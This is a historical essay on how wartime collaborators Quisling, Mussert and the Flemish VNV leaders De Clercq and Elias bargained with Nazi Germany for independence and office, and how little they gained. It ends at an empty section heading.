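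Quisling blamed his fall on Norwegian intriguers. In a speech from the occupation years (*Den virkelige folkeviljen*, Virksomme ord), he said people had assured him that the King would return and the fighting would stop if he stepped down. He called 15 April the day Norway lost its freedom and independence, and credited their recovery to his party's perseverance and German magnanimity. But Palmstrøm and Torgersen document that on 18 April Hitler had ordered that Germany could begin exploiting the Norwegian economy and should treat Norway as an "enemy state" for that purpose.

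### Terboven tries to get rid of him

Terboven disliked Quisling and saw no use for him. Over the summer of 1940, he tried to get the Storting to agree to a compliant government. Time's *Norway*, a press report from that autumn, describes his demand that parliament depose the King and hand its powers to a new council. Quisling was an obstacle to these talks, so on 25 June Terboven made him give up the leadership of NS and take a leave of absence in Germany.

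Raeder and Rosenberg, Quisling's patrons in Berlin, spoke up for him, and on 16 August he met Hitler and won him over. Terboven would have to let Quisling rebuild the party and bring his men into the administration. Mispelkamp sees the summer's quarrel as a struggle over who should run Norway, and whether as the leader of a partly self-governing nation or as a German figurehead. Admiral Hermann Boehm, the navy's commander in Norway, sided with Quisling and quarrelled with Terboven for more than two more years. In November 1940 Joseph Goebbels, the propaganda minister, noted in his diary that Hitler was not so satisfied with Terboven's work. Goebbels suspected that the navy had misled Hitler.

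Neither Terboven nor Quisling could remove the other. An online chronology of the occupation, *September 1940*, records that on 4 September Terboven advised Hitler against working with NS or giving Quisling any post. Over the next few days Quisling asked Hitler to replace Terboven. Hitler kept both men until the end of the war.

The talks with the Storting failed in September. On the 25th Terboven announced on the radio that the royal house would not return, and he dissolved every party except NS. He said the Norwegians' only road to freedom and independence led "through Nasjonal Samling". This was the first time a German with real power in Norway had publicly connected independence with Quisling's movement. Terboven also appointed thirteen state councillors to run the ministries. Palmstrøm and Torgersen count ten NS members among them, while the Storting's *When dictatorship supplanted democracy*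 counts nine. Quisling was not one of the thirteen. He controlled them only as their party leader, and they answered to Terboven.

### Volunteers for the SS

Quisling still needed something to bargain with. In October 1940 he wrote a memorandum on relations with Germany that proposed a "Greater Nordic League", and on 5 December he flew to Berlin to negotiate Norway's independence. He returned a week later, having promised to recruit Norwegians for the SS.

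Quisling reasoned that Germany would have no cause to annex a country whose men fought beside its own. But his recruits were strengthening the SS, the organisation most likely to abolish Norway. He saw some of this danger and opposed plans for an SS formation in Norway that would be loyal only to Hitler. In the spring of 1941, during a dispute over finance in which he threatened to resign, he accepted a Norwegian SS on condition that it formed a branch of NS.

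Himmler came to Oslo in January 1941 to oversee the preparations. The American magazine Time, in another article headed *Norway*, reported that he told the Norwegians they could not hope for freedom even after a German victory, though the magazine was reporting in wartime and may well have embellished his words. Quisling got very little in return for his first volunteers. By the end of 1941 Terboven had allowed the state councillors to call themselves ministers and had given the party secretariat its independence.

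### Minister president, 1 February 1942

In January 1942 Terboven told Quisling that Hitler had approved a transfer of power. The Germans had at first intended to hand over sovereignty, but by the middle of the month Hitler had decided to keep the Reichskommissariat until Germany made peace with Norway, which he would not do until the war in the east was over. So when Quisling became minister president at a ceremony at Akershus Castle on 1 February, Terboven remained Reichskommissar.

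Quisling's proclamation, which Palmstrøm and Torgersen reprint, gave him on paper all the authority that the constitution had divided between the King and the Storting. He could make laws that contradicted the constitution if the minister of justice countersigned them and a preamble declared them valid despite the conflict. He held weekly government meetings, at first in an office building and then in the Royal Palace, according to regjeringen.no's *Illegal Vidkun Quisling government in Oslo 1942-1945*. He appointed and dismissed ministers, ran the civil service and local government, and issued 231 laws in 1942.

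The Germans kept control of the country. Hitler's decree of April 1940 remained in force, and Terboven kept all the powers it had given him. From September 1941 an SS court could also try Norwegians who broke his ordinances, and it sentenced more than 150 of them to death. On the day he declared martial law in Trondheim in October 1942, the Germans shot ten well-known citizens. The army commander answered to Berlin, and the occupiers drew whatever they needed from the Bank of Norway, about seven million kroner a day.

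Palmstrøm and Torgersen note that Terboven's decrees filled barely 200 pages of his gazette over the whole occupation, while those of Quisling and the NS ministers filled more than 3,500 pages of the Norwegian one. Palmstrøm and Torgersen were writing for a prosecution and wanted to show that Germany was responsible for everything, but their explanation of the difference is convincing. Quisling's ministers did the daily work of administration for the Germans, who made the important decisions themselves.

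### The peace talks

Quisling called his appointment a decisive step towards complete independence, and he soon asked Hitler for more. In Berlin on 13 February 1942, he requested a peace treaty that would end the occupation, German recognition of Norwegian sovereignty, and Terboven's recall. In return, Norway would ally itself with Germany, reintroduce conscription so that a Norwegian army could fight on the German side, and join the Anti-Comintern Pact, Germany's alliance against communism.

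The conscript army and the treaty were the most substantial offer Quisling ever made. The army would have been far more useful to Germany than a few thousand volunteers, and the treaty would have given Germany a legal basis for its presence in Norway. But Quisling could deliver the army only if Norwegians obeyed him, and within weeks they showed they would not.

On 5 February Quisling signed laws that put all children between ten and eighteen into an NS youth organisation and all teachers into a Nazi professional association. Most of the country's 14,000 teachers refused to join. The authorities arrested about 1,300 of them and shipped 500 to forced labour in the far north. The bishops and most of the clergy gave up their state offices in protest. The teachers did not give in, and the government had to abandon the plan. Quisling admitted that year, in words Henningsen quotes, that the teachers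 had ruined everything for him.

The German high command noted on 1 May that organised resistance to Quisling had begun, and the peace talks stalled. The teachers had weakened his case for a treaty, but Hitler had ruled out an early peace before Quisling took office and would probably have refused him even if he had been more popular. Mispelkamp quotes Hitler as saying on 5 April 1942 that Norwegians and Danes must always understand that the Germans were building a "Germanic Reich".

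On 11 August Hitler refused, postponing all further negotiations until after the war, and Quisling learned that he could no longer write to Hitler directly. The ban mattered a great deal because every success Quisling had had since 1940 had come from bypassing Terboven. He also lost his most useful friend in Berlin when Raeder's command ended in 1943.

Quisling presented Hitler's refusal to his party as a reason for patience. In his speech to its congress on 25 September, *Det nye Europa* (Quisling 1942), he said that nobody could settle the details of relations with Germany while the war took up every effort, and asked members to leave the question to the leadership. He also announced that more than 3,000 new volunteers had come forward in a little over a month, so they had begun to enlist very soon after the refusal. He insisted that they were not offered in exchange for any German concession.

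That was true in that Germany had conceded nothing. But elsewhere in the speech Quisling argued that a people who took no part in the fighting would lose its rank as a nation, and that the first condition of independence was the will and ability to defend oneself. He was still offering soldiers in exchange for sovereignty, but now he was providing the soldiers first.

Quisling tried to show his loyalty in other ways too. In the autumn of 1942 Norwegian police and NS men helped the Germans arrest the country's Jews, and a law of 26 October confiscated their property. About 750 people were deported, and Palmstrøm and Torgersen knew of only 13 who had returned. Hans Fredrik Dahl, Quisling's biographer, thinks that Quisling may not have known exactly when the first ship would leave, but that he afterwards presented the deportations as his own initiative to prove his loyalty to Germany. In February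 1943 Quisling's government also ordered Norwegians to register for compulsory labour for the German war effort, but so many evaded it that the scheme failed.

### The promise of September 1943

After Stalingrad, Germany needed more from its collaborators, and Quisling grew bolder. In a speech in April 1943 he attacked Germany for refusing to say what it planned for Europe after the war, and he then put his complaints to Hitler in person.

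Some accounts date Hitler's promise of independence to this meeting, but in Dahl's biography Hitler remained unmoved in April, Quisling felt betrayed, and Hitler committed himself only in September. Of the two dates, only September 1943 is supported by a contemporary text. On 26 September Terboven read a message from Hitler to leading NS members in Oslo, and the Northern Advocate's *Hitler Proclaims Fanatical Resolve* (1943) printed it two days later from an Oslo radio broadcast. Hitler may have said something encouraging in April. In a radio speech shortly before the German surrender, *Hitler er død* (Quisling 1945), Quisling claimed that Hitler, the German foreign minister and Terboven had all repeatedly declared that Norway would recover its independence. But he gave no dates, and he was defending his record.

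According to that text, Hitler's unchangeable will was that after victory a "national and socialist Norway should arise in liberty and independence". Norway would surrender "those functions only which are essential for the security of Europe for all time".

This promise was better than most of what collaborators heard from German officials, because it was public and came from the only man who could keep it. But it would take effect only after a German victory, which was very unlikely by September 1943. Hitler also did not say which functions he meant. Defence would surely have been among them, and foreign policy and control of the ports could easily have followed. Slovakia had given up much the same things in its treaty of 1939, so even if Germany had won and Hitler had kept his word, Norway might have been no freer than Slovakia. Germany gave up nothing by making the promise, and Terboven,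 who read it out and whom Quisling had been trying to remove for three years, continued to govern the country.

### What Quisling gained, and his last request

Quisling and his party received some real benefits. NS was the only legal party for four and a half years, and its members became ministers and mayors. It had been a tiny sect in 1939. Henningsen puts its membership at the end of the war at 50,000, though other counts are lower. Quisling held the highest Norwegian office for more than three years, against the wishes of Terboven, the most powerful German in the country. He was still in office when Germany surrendered in May 1945, and a Norwegian firing squad shot him five months later.

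Germany gave up little by granting all of this. Putting NS members in office meant it needed fewer administrators of its own, and the party's monopoly silenced its opponents. Quisling never came close to getting peace, sovereignty or Terboven's departure, because granting them would have meant losing control of a long coastline facing Britain. The only promise of any importance to Quisling that Germany kept was Hitler's vague guarantee, in April 1940, that he would have some position.

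In his last radio speech, Quisling claimed that he had kept the Norwegian administration intact and spared the country much suffering. Palmstrøm and Torgersen, who had no wish to help him, concede that Norway suffered less than most occupied countries, but it is hard to give Quisling the credit. His school laws provoked one of the worst confrontations of the occupation, and he did not protect Norway from German demands for money. Norway's occupation costs per head were higher than those of any other occupied country for which Palmstrøm and Torgersen had figures.

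Quisling saw Hitler for the last time in January 1945. According to Dahl, Quisling offered Norwegian support for the final phase of the war in return for more autonomy and an end to German interference in Norwegian affairs. Hitler turned him down and confirmed the scorched-earth policy in the far north, where German troops had been driving out the population and burning houses since the autumn. The Germans also wanted Quisling to sign a demand for the execution of thousands of alleged saboteurs. He refused, and Terboven stormed out of the meeting. Quisling broke down in tears when he later described the visit to a friend. He was convinced that without a settlement, Norwegians would always regard him as a traitor.

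## The Netherlands, 1940 to 1944: Mussert's party and the government it never formed

Until August 1942 Quisling could bypass Terboven and write directly to Hitler, and sometimes he got his way. His Dutch counterpart, Anton Mussert, could see Hitler only by going through Reichskommissar Seyss-Inquart, and usually made a concession first.

Mussert, a hydraulic engineer, founded the NSB in Utrecht in December 1931. It was much bigger than Quisling's party. Kwiet (1968), in *Reichskommissariat Niederlande*, puts its vote in the provincial elections of 1935 at 300,000, nearly eight percent. But its share fell to 4.2 percent in 1937, and by the spring of 1940 it had only about 29,000 members. Mussert met Hitler in Berlin in November 1936 and came home believing in him. Orlow (1999), in *A Difficult Relationship of Unequal Relatives*, describes the NSB's admiration for the Nazi party as entirely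 one-sided.

### What Mussert expected in May 1940

Mussert wanted to lead an independent national socialist Netherlands, allied to Germany and enlarged by Flanders. In April 1940 he told a German intelligence officer that he would most like to fight on the German side, but that a new government would have to look like a rescuer in an emergency. He said he had 50,000 men, far more than his party's real membership.

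The Germans did not tell Mussert when they would attack. On 10 May he hid on a farm while the Dutch authorities, in a panic, arrested almost 10,000 people. A week later he gave a German lieutenant his plan for a provisional administration. The army would temporarily handle foreign policy, defence and the colonies, and the NSB would get the other ministries. On 19 May he read in a newspaper that Hitler had appointed Seyss-Inquart to govern the Netherlands.

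On 21 May Mussert asked one of Ribbentrop's envoys to get him a meeting with Hitler before the new Reichskommissar arrived, and mentioned that he had prepared maps. Kwiet doubts that anyone passed the message on. Four days later Hitler wrote to Mussolini that Mussert had apparently been shot. Dutch officers had in fact shot Mussert's brother, an army colonel, because they took him for a traitor.

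### Why Seyss-Inquart kept the civil servants

The Dutch queen and her ministers had escaped to London, but the secretaries-general had stayed to run the ministries. They had warned the Germans that they would not take orders from a Mussert government formed under German protection. Seyss-Inquart therefore had to choose between a working administration and a small, widely hated party, and he kept the administration. According to Hirschfeld, in *Zur Kollaboration der Niederländer mit der deutschen Besatzungsmacht 1940-1945*, the civil servants stayed because they hoped to keep Dutch Nazis out of public office, and for a while they succeeded.

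Hitler instructed Seyss-Inquart to win the Dutch over and to leave the country formally independent, partly so that Britain would have no excuse to seize the Dutch East Indies. Quisling's failure in April had put Hitler off installing a similar government in the Netherlands. Seyss-Inquart also had orders to see a national socialist government formed "at a suitable time", but he hoped the Dutch would come round to Nazism on their own. He therefore tolerated the Nederlandse Unie, a new conservative movement that soon had about 800,000 members.

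On 5 June he told Mussert that he could expect to take power if he won over a considerable part of the population. Mussert made this almost impossible at a rally on 22 June, when he presented the party's large bronze bell to Göring, the commander of the German air force, five weeks after German bombers had devastated Rotterdam.

Mussert's legal adviser, Johan Carp, then devised a plan for him to take power without winning more support. The constitution allowed the Council of State to exercise royal authority when the monarch was absent and the succession uncertain. Carp proposed that Seyss-Inquart dismiss the councillors and appoint NSB men, who would make Mussert regent. As regent, he could then ban rival movements and negotiate peace with Germany. On 16 August Seyss-Inquart rejected the plan as too far-reaching.

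### The first audience, September 1940

Seyss-Inquart and Fritz Schmidt, the Nazi party's representative in his administration, instead offered Mussert a meeting with Hitler and asked him to put his ideas in writing first. In a memorandum of 27 August, Mussert proposed a league of Germanic peoples with a common army and economy. A Dutch state that included Flanders would be a member. Hitler would lead the league as "Germanic leader", not as German head of state.

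Before Seyss-Inquart took the memorandum to Berlin, he had Mussert sign a declaration that placed the welfare of the Dutch people in Hitler's hands and ended with the words "we await your orders". Mussert also took two steps he had resisted, agreeing to a Dutch SS as a branch of his party and making Meinoud Rost van Tonningen, his most dangerous rival, a deputy leader.

Hitler received Mussert on 23 September and talked at length about Germanic history. In *Anton Musserts verzekeringspolis voor Nederland*, Van den Berg (2017) reconstructs Hitler's promises from the notes of Mussert's deputy, Kees van Geelkerken. Hitler said he valued the idea of a league and that Seyss-Inquart would help Mussert eventually gain the leadership of the Netherlands, but he set no date for either. He also assured Mussert that nothing the Germanic peoples had conquered would be lost. Mussert took this as a guarantee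 that Germany would not annex his country, but it makes much more sense as a reference to the Dutch colonies.

### Rost van Tonningen and the Dutch SS

Rost van Tonningen wanted the Netherlands to become part of a Greater Germanic Reich, and he had known Himmler for years. On 2 June 1940, the evening he returned from French captivity, he met Himmler and Seyss-Inquart, who decided to set up a Dutch SS. Seyss-Inquart then gave him the job of bringing the Dutch socialists under Nazi control. He failed, but Bergen and Clement argue in *Kopstukken van de NSB* that Seyss-Inquart kept him on to push Mussert away from his goal of a Greater Netherlands. In 1941 Rost became head of the central bank, one of the highest posts any NSB member received.

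Henk Feldmeijer, the leader of the Dutch SS, was formally Mussert's subordinate but took his lead from Himmler, who hoped to convert the NSB from within. Himmler wrote to Seyss-Inquart on 1 January 1941 of his aim to bring nine million people back into the German community "with a firm and yet very soft hand".

The rivalry left Mussert competing with members of his own party for German favour. He did not want Dutch volunteers to join the SS, but the German army was not taking any, so from February 1941 he recruited for the Waffen-SS, the military branch of the SS. He hoped the volunteers would come home as good soldiers and strengthen the case for Dutch independence. He later played down how keenly he had recruited.

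### The oath and the one-party state, December 1941

Himmler also wanted the Dutch SS to swear loyalty to Hitler. In a second memorandum, in July 1941, Mussert objected that if Germans organised the police and decided what Dutch schools taught, the Netherlands would become a German colony. Seyss-Inquart stopped the memorandum from reaching Hitler and warned Mussert that if he fought the SS, relations between the two of them would become purely formal. Mussert backed down and offered to take an oath himself. He reasoned that swearing loyalty to Hitler as leader of the Germanic peoples, rather than as German head of state, would leave the Netherlands independent.

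Mussert also appealed to Göring in September 1941, bringing old maps to show that the Netherlands had once been independent of the Holy Roman Empire. Göring replied that to him Dutch and German were the same.

Mussert swore his oath at his second wartime meeting with Hitler, on 12 December 1941. In return, Hitler promised never to ask him for anything against Dutch interests. Hitler also told him that Flanders leaned towards Germany and insisted that the Germanic peoples had to come together, but did not say how. Mussert kept the oath secret from his members.

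That same month Seyss-Inquart announced that the only Dutch political will he recognised was that of the NSB. He dissolved every other political organisation, including the Nederlandse Unie and some tiny parties that wanted annexation. The monopoly was a real gain for Mussert, but it did not include any share in government. By then Seyss-Inquart had failed to win the Dutch over by milder means.

Hitler was less friendly in private than in his promise. On 5 February 1942 he asked his dinner guests why he should conquer a free country only to give it back its freedom, and said that whoever had shed blood also had the right to rule.

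### Leader of the Dutch People, December 1942

Quisling's appointment as minister president in February 1942 raised Mussert's hopes, and he revived the Council of State plan. Hanns Rauter, the SS and police chief in the Netherlands, reported that Mussert expected to take power in mid-May and was therefore keeping his party's stormtroopers back from the eastern front. In May the Dutch SS took its oath to Hitler after all, and Mussert won only the right to administer it himself, in Himmler's presence.

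In September Seyss-Inquart considered making Mussert prime minister. The idea became more serious after Mussert promised 300,000 Dutchmen for the eastern front, about three times his party's peak membership. Hitler refused in October. Mussert later claimed that the talks had failed because he wanted to separate the police from the SS.

Mussert saw Hitler again on 10 December 1942, this time with a written list of requests. He wanted a permanent settlement of the Dutch state's place in Europe, a say in all domestic affairs, and a statement from Hitler against the people obstructing him. According to Bormann's record, Hitler answered that Quisling's government had brought nothing but trouble and that it would have been better had it never existed. He said he could make no promises about the future, but the Dutch would naturally take part in the discussions when the time came. He also thought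 that a Reich of separate states would fall apart, which ruled out the league Mussert had been proposing since 1940.

According to Mussert, Hitler called him Leader of the Dutch People and promised to make no decisions about the Netherlands without first discussing them with him. Bormann left this out of his account. Seyss-Inquart publicly confirmed the title a few days later, and Bergen and Clement print the speech in which he explained what it meant.

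- German offices under Seyss-Inquart had to consult Mussert, or party bodies he named, on important administrative measures and especially on appointments.
- They did not need his consent. Where the interests of the occupying power came first, Seyss-Inquart kept the final decision.

A decree of 30 January 1943 put the arrangement into force. Mussert thought it gave him a veto, and van den Berg also describes the decree as requiring Mussert's approval. But the speech required only consultation, and van den Berg agrees that Seyss-Inquart always had the last word. The duty to consult also did not cover everyone with power. As TracesOfWar explains, the armed forces had their own commander, and Rauter answered to Himmler as well as to Seyss-Inquart. Mussert could not make laws, appoint a mayor or give orders to the police.

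Mussert was allowed to set up an advisory office, which he called the Secretariat of State. Carp headed it, and Mussert named representatives for different areas of policy. The party's weekly paper presented them almost as a cabinet. Unlike Quisling's ministers, who ran departments, they only gave opinions, which Seyss-Inquart was free to ignore.

### The break with Himmler, 1943

Mussert soon realised that the title meant little. In May 1943 he wrote a third memorandum, asking Hitler to take a position on German "imperialist" policy and on the SS. On 5 June he accused Feldmeijer, who was present, of working for annexation. A few weeks later Schmidt, his closest German ally, killed himself. Schmidt had been a doubtful ally since at least September 1941, when Mussert's propaganda chief warned Mussert that Schmidt was telling audiences in Germany that Dutch independence was unworkable.

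Hitler had no time for the memorandum and sent Mussert to Himmler. At their meeting on 8 July, Himmler spoke openly of leading the Dutch into the Greater Germanic Reich, as Hitler had laid down. He called a union of the Dutch and the Flemings madness. He said he had worked with Hitler for seventeen years and knew his policy.

At his last meeting with Hitler, on 2 December 1943, Mussert wanted a ruling on the expression "Greater German Reich", which he thought sounded imperialist, and protection for religious freedom. Hitler said he had no wish to make the Dutch give up their nationality and would leave religion alone. He could not say how the Germanic peoples would be joined together. Mussert went home satisfied, as he had after each of their earlier meetings.

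Mussert never saw Hitler again. In September 1944 thousands of NSB members fled to Germany, and the party practically stopped functioning. Bergen, in *Aan de verkeerde kant*, records that his fifth and last memorandum, written late that year, brought him only polite greetings months later.

### Mayors, officials and members

Ordinary members gained more from the occupation than their leader did. In June 1940 Seyss-Inquart lifted the ban on NSB members in the civil service. Party membership rose to more than 86,000 by October 1941 and by some accounts peaked at about 100,000, but it had dropped to 63,000 by the end of 1943.

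The central government had always appointed Dutch mayors, so Seyss-Inquart could install NSB men without holding an election. One was in office in Hilversum by December 1940, when he conducted Rost's wedding. In Vlaardingen, near Rotterdam, the pre-war mayor stayed until 1943, and an NSB member, Willem Hansen, then held the post until 1945, according to Mathijssen's *Goed of fout. Vlaardingse burgemeesters in oorlogstijd* (2013). Wouters (2007), reviewing Peter Romijn's study of the wartime mayors, notes that Romijn strongly disagrees with the common view that such men were incompetent.

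Carp rose to a senior post in provincial government and in 1941 became president of a new court in The Hague. Other members ran the propaganda department, the main trade union federation and the farmers' organisation. NSB men also joined the police, and some earned bounties for hunting Jews.

Hirschfeld shows that all these jobs brought Mussert so little power because a member who took office answered to the German who had appointed him, and no longer to the party. This happened with the Landwacht, an armed force created in 1943 to protect NSB members from the resistance. Rauter gradually brought it under SS control, and its inspector-general, the NSB co-founder Van Geelkerken, did little to stop him. Mussert asked Seyss-Inquart to dismiss Van Geelkerken, but Himmler prevented it, and Mussert could only expel Van Geelkerken from the party.

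### Outplayed nationalist or willing instrument?

The Germans who dealt with Mussert had a low opinion of him. Seyss-Inquart called him a liberal nationalist attempting fascist methods and, in a report to Hitler, described him as a typical Dutchman with an inferiority complex. In May 1943 Seyss-Inquart told Rauter and Feldmeijer that he would like to see Mussert disappear from politics, but he kept him because the occupation needed the NSB. That July, Himmler told his wife that Mussert was "a small, narrow-minded man".

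After the war Mussert claimed that the NSB had been an insurance policy for the Dutch in case Hitler won, and that without it Germany would certainly have annexed the country. No one can test this, because Germany lost. But Hitler had his own reasons for leaving annexation undecided, and there is little sign that Mussert's loyalty was one of them. A Dutch court sentenced Mussert to death at the end of 1945, and a firing squad shot him the following May.

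Kwiet sees Mussert as a man blinded by trust and by the belief that he was destined to lead, who let the Germans extort one declaration of obedience after another. Hirschfeld accepts that Mussert sincerely wanted to preserve a Dutch state, but concludes that the NSB made itself an instrument of German interests because it expected them to match its own in the long run. Van den Berg also sees vanity in him, and thinks he sometimes had doubts. Mussert's secretary remembered him standing in front of Hitler's portrait and wondering aloud whether he could trust Hitler.

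Kwiet's explanation is most convincing for 1940, when Mussert knew very little about German plans, and much less so for the later years. By July 1943 Göring had told Mussert that he saw no difference between Dutch and German, Hitler had rejected a league of separate states, and Himmler had told Mussert what would become of the Netherlands. Mussert still went on helping the Germans. He did quarrel with the SS, but mostly over who should rule the Netherlands, and he accepted much of its violence. When Rauter and Feldmeijer planned secret murders in 1943 to avenge resistance attacks, Mussert objected and proposed deporting people to German camps instead.

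## Flanders, 1940 to 1944: self-rule sought, annexation decreed

The Vlaamsch Nationaal Verbond (VNV), founded in 1933 and led by a village schoolteacher named Staf De Clercq, shared Mussert's aim of joining Flanders to the Netherlands. It wanted to break up Belgium, unite the country's Dutch-speaking north with the Dutch in a state it called Dietsland, and hold power in the new Flanders.

*The Improbable Minority* (Dalle Mulle 2025) points out that the Flemish nationalists had no obvious patron abroad. The Dutch government kept its distance, which helped push the radicals towards Germany. But many German nationalists regarded the Flemings as Low Germans, and therefore as part of the German people. The VNV was seeking national recognition from men who mostly did not consider the Flemings a separate nation.

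### What the Germans gave in 1940

De Clercq had secret contacts with German military intelligence before the war. In 1940 he asked for the unification of the Netherlands, and his party argued for it on grounds of culture, economic need and even living space, according to Meyers in *De Frans-Vlaamse collaborateurs en hun contacten met de Belgische flaminganten*. The Germans never agreed, and in 1942 they banned the idea of a united Netherlands.

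On 14 July 1940 Hitler put off a final decision on Belgium. The Belgian state would continue for the time being, but the German army was to favour the Flemings. Hitler still hoped that summer to come to terms with Britain, and he could bargain over Belgium more easily while its status was unsettled. A Flemish or Greater Netherlands state would also have been an obstacle if he later chose to annex the country.

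The most popular result of this policy was the early release of Flemish prisoners of war. Germany had captured more than 200,000 Belgian soldiers. It sent most of the Flemish conscripts home within months but kept about 65,000 men, most of them French speakers, in the camps until 1945. The releases benefited tens of thousands of families, but the VNV had not negotiated them. Germany released the men because of the language they spoke, regardless of whether they supported De Clercq.

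The VNV itself received public offices. Eggert Reeder, the head of the military administration, wanted pro-German officials, and the VNV had about 30,000 members to choose from. Members became mayors and provincial governors. Gerard Romsée, a VNV man, ran the interior ministry as secretary-general, and in 1941 he put Emiel Van Coppenolle, a colonel who had been in a German prison camp, in charge of the national police. *Greep naar de macht*, De Wever's (1994) history of the party, records that by the summer of 1943 Reeder counted about 1,300 VNV members in leading public posts and said he had nobody to replace them with.

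These posts gave the VNV some leverage, since it could threaten to withdraw its mayors. Himmler later complained that it had often got its way with the army by doing so. But Reeder assured Himmler in October 1943 that he had only ever backed the VNV for practical reasons and would stop once it did German interests more harm than good.

### The Flemish Legion

By December 1940 De Clercq accepted that the VNV would have to provide soldiers. But Hitler had given the SS the right to recruit in the "Germanic" countries, and the SS was already sponsoring a small Flemish SS that wanted annexation. In April 1941 De Clercq told his members to volunteer for the Waffen-SS, hoping to gain control of the Flemish SS in return, but only a few hundred did.

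The invasion of the Soviet Union seemed to give him a chance of better terms. On 8 July he announced a Flemish Legion. The German high command had already assigned Flemish volunteers to the SS, but rumours spread that the legion would be an independent army under its own officers and would later merge with its Dutch counterpart.

De Clercq did get a written agreement, which he signed on 2 August with Karl Leib, the SS captain in charge of recruiting in Flanders. By then nearly all the men in the first contingent had signed their service contracts, and they left four days later. In *„Rebellen" an der Ostfront*, an article on the Flemish volunteers, De Wever finds it remarkable how much of what the VNV wanted was in the text. The agreement even gave De Clercq a say in choosing the commander. Most of the other terms failed within months.

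| What the agreement provided | What happened |
|---|---|
| VNV men would serve together in their own companies | The SS put them in a mixed regiment. More than half refused, and the camp commander moved them to the Dutch legion |
| VNV officers and NCOs would lead them where possible | The Legion left for the front with 25 German and 14 Flemish officers, and 78 German NCOs and one Fleming |
| Three senior VNV men would act as liaison officers and look after the volunteers | The camp commander refused to deal with "political commissars". The most important of the three, Reimond Tollenaere, died at the front in January 1942 |
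| Frans Daels, a well-known professor, would run the medical service | The service came to nothing, and Daels turned against recruiting |
| The men would have a Catholic chaplain | SS offices in Berlin turned him away in November 1941. The Waffen-SS had no chaplains |

The camp commander, an SS colonel named Reich, said he had never heard of the agreement. According to Tollenaere, he talked of putting Leib in a concentration camp for making it. De Wever has found no evidence that Leib was acting on orders from Gottlob Berger, the SS recruiting chief, who had already decided to replace Leib. Leib may have written down whatever De Clercq asked for to get enough recruits, or Berger may have let him do it so that his successor could start afresh. Germany broke a signed agreement on the Legion, but it is uncertain whether Leib had the authority to bind the SS. The words "where possible" in the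 agreement also gave the Germans an excuse for the shortage of Flemish officers, many of whom did lack training.

Berger had the Legion re-established as a separate unit on 24 September. He did this because he was worried that Flemings serving alongside Dutchmen would come to like the idea of a Greater Netherlands, not because he wanted to honour the agreement.

The volunteers smuggled letters home past the censors. A doctor named Soenens, who had gone with the first contingent and returned, reported that the Germans there regarded Flanders as a lost piece of Germany and Dutch as a German dialect. Some of the men no longer dared to call themselves Catholics or VNV members. Soenens warned that if the party kept sending recruits, it could not later claim that the Germans had deceived it.

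De Clercq ignored him. He visited the Legion in October 1941, dropped some of the original terms and asked again for the chaplain and for more Flemish officers. In March 1942 he sent Himmler a long list of complaints through Reeder, and in September he sent Reeder another, insisting that it remain strictly confidential. He was competing with the Flemish SS to supply more men, so he could not publicly admit that the Legion had gone wrong. Meanwhile the SS was winning over some of his followers. Berger noted with satisfaction in September 1942 that Flemish volunteers were turning away from the Greater Netherlands and towards a Greater Germany.

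De Clercq died that October, and Hendrik Elias, a lawyer, succeeded him. In May 1943 Himmler ordered the Legion converted into an SS assault brigade called "Langemarck", without informing Elias. The men had to join the Waffen-SS. The other "Germanic" legions at least kept their countries' names when the SS absorbed them. De Wever estimates that about 10,000 Flemings in all volunteered for the Legion and the Waffen-SS.

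### DeVlag and the break with the SS

At home the SS was building up a rival party. DeVlag, the German-Flemish Working Group, began in the mid-1930s as a circle of academics who organised university exchanges. Its leader, Jef Van de Wiele, was a teacher with a doctorate in literature. *Archief DeVlag*, a guide to the movement's papers at CegeSoma, the Belgian research centre on the war, describes how the SS absorbed it gradually and secretly. By 1942 Van de Wiele was writing that there would be no Dietsch state because none was allowed. That October Berger told him to extend DeVlag's activities into every field, and by the end of the year Van de Wiele claimed that its local cells had grown from 75 to 325.

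Reeder protected the VNV from the SS, but he also protected DeVlag. In April 1942 he stopped De Clercq from forbidding VNV members to belong to DeVlag as well. He told Himmler that DeVlag was a cutting that still had to take root.

The end of the Legion angered the VNV so much that Elias had to respond. On 14 August 1943 he told his party council that the VNV would no longer recruit for the Waffen-SS or take part in SS and Hitler Youth programmes. De Wever calls this break with the SS unique in occupied Europe. It was incomplete, however, because Elias promised Reeder that he would not obstruct recruiting, and the party newspaper kept printing notices of where volunteers could enlist. Elias also continued to support the German war effort and accepted compulsory labour.

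Himmler called this blackmail. He told Reeder to find out which public posts in each town and village could be taken over by men from DeVlag or from Rex, the French-speaking fascist movement. Nothing suggests that Reeder did so. On 17 October Elias finally banned double membership, and again the SS did not retaliate, perhaps because its recruiters had just told Himmler that they still needed the VNV. Instead, the SS and the Hitler Youth leadership set up a Flemish Hitler Youth. Reeder reported that both the VNV and Germany's opponents took this as proof that Germany meant to annex Flanders.

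### The meeting with Himmler

Within two months, on 8 December 1943, Elias told Richard Jungclaus, Himmler's representative in Brussels, that he would submit unconditionally to Himmler's wishes, even if that meant resigning or dissolving the VNV. A week later he wrote to Himmler that he no longer considered a Dietsch state indispensable, or even possible at present. The VNV had asked for a new state in 1940, but Elias now asked only for a guarantee that the Flemings would keep their language, culture and identity. In return he offered full cooperation with the SS.

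Berger was delighted and told Himmler that Elias was capitulating. But Elias was less submissive when he met Himmler. He travelled with Van de Wiele to Berlin, where they joined Himmler's special train on 29 February 1944. The talks began shortly before midnight on the way to Salzburg and continued the next day. Goovaerts, in *Wiele, Jef van de*, a biographical entry on the DeVlag leader, dates the confrontation to 27 February, but De Wever's day-by-day reconstruction of the journey shows that the party did not leave until the 28th.

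No record made at the time of the talks survives, so what we know of them comes almost entirely from what the two Flemings said after the war. But Elias described his demands to VNV officials in the spring of 1944, and one of the listeners made a report. Elias said he had asked Himmler to reduce DeVlag to a cultural association, to abolish the Flemish Hitler Youth, and to have the highest German authorities recognise the VNV's idea of the nation. In a later account he listed four demands.

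Himmler replied that he recognised a Dutch language but no Flemish nation, because the whole coast from Dunkirk to Memel was Low German. He said that self-rule was a matter for the future, but that Germany would never give up the mouths of the Rhine, Meuse and Scheldt. He refused to restrain DeVlag, saying that it and the VNV had to fight it out until the healthier movement won. Elias again offered to dissolve the VNV, and Himmler urged him to carry on.

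Elias obtained a truce between the two movements and a promise, which De Wever considers empty, that the Langemarck brigade could call itself Flemish. On 1 March Himmler also ordered Jungclaus and the security police chief in Brussels to arrest Elias if he did not support annexation.

### Why Elias stayed

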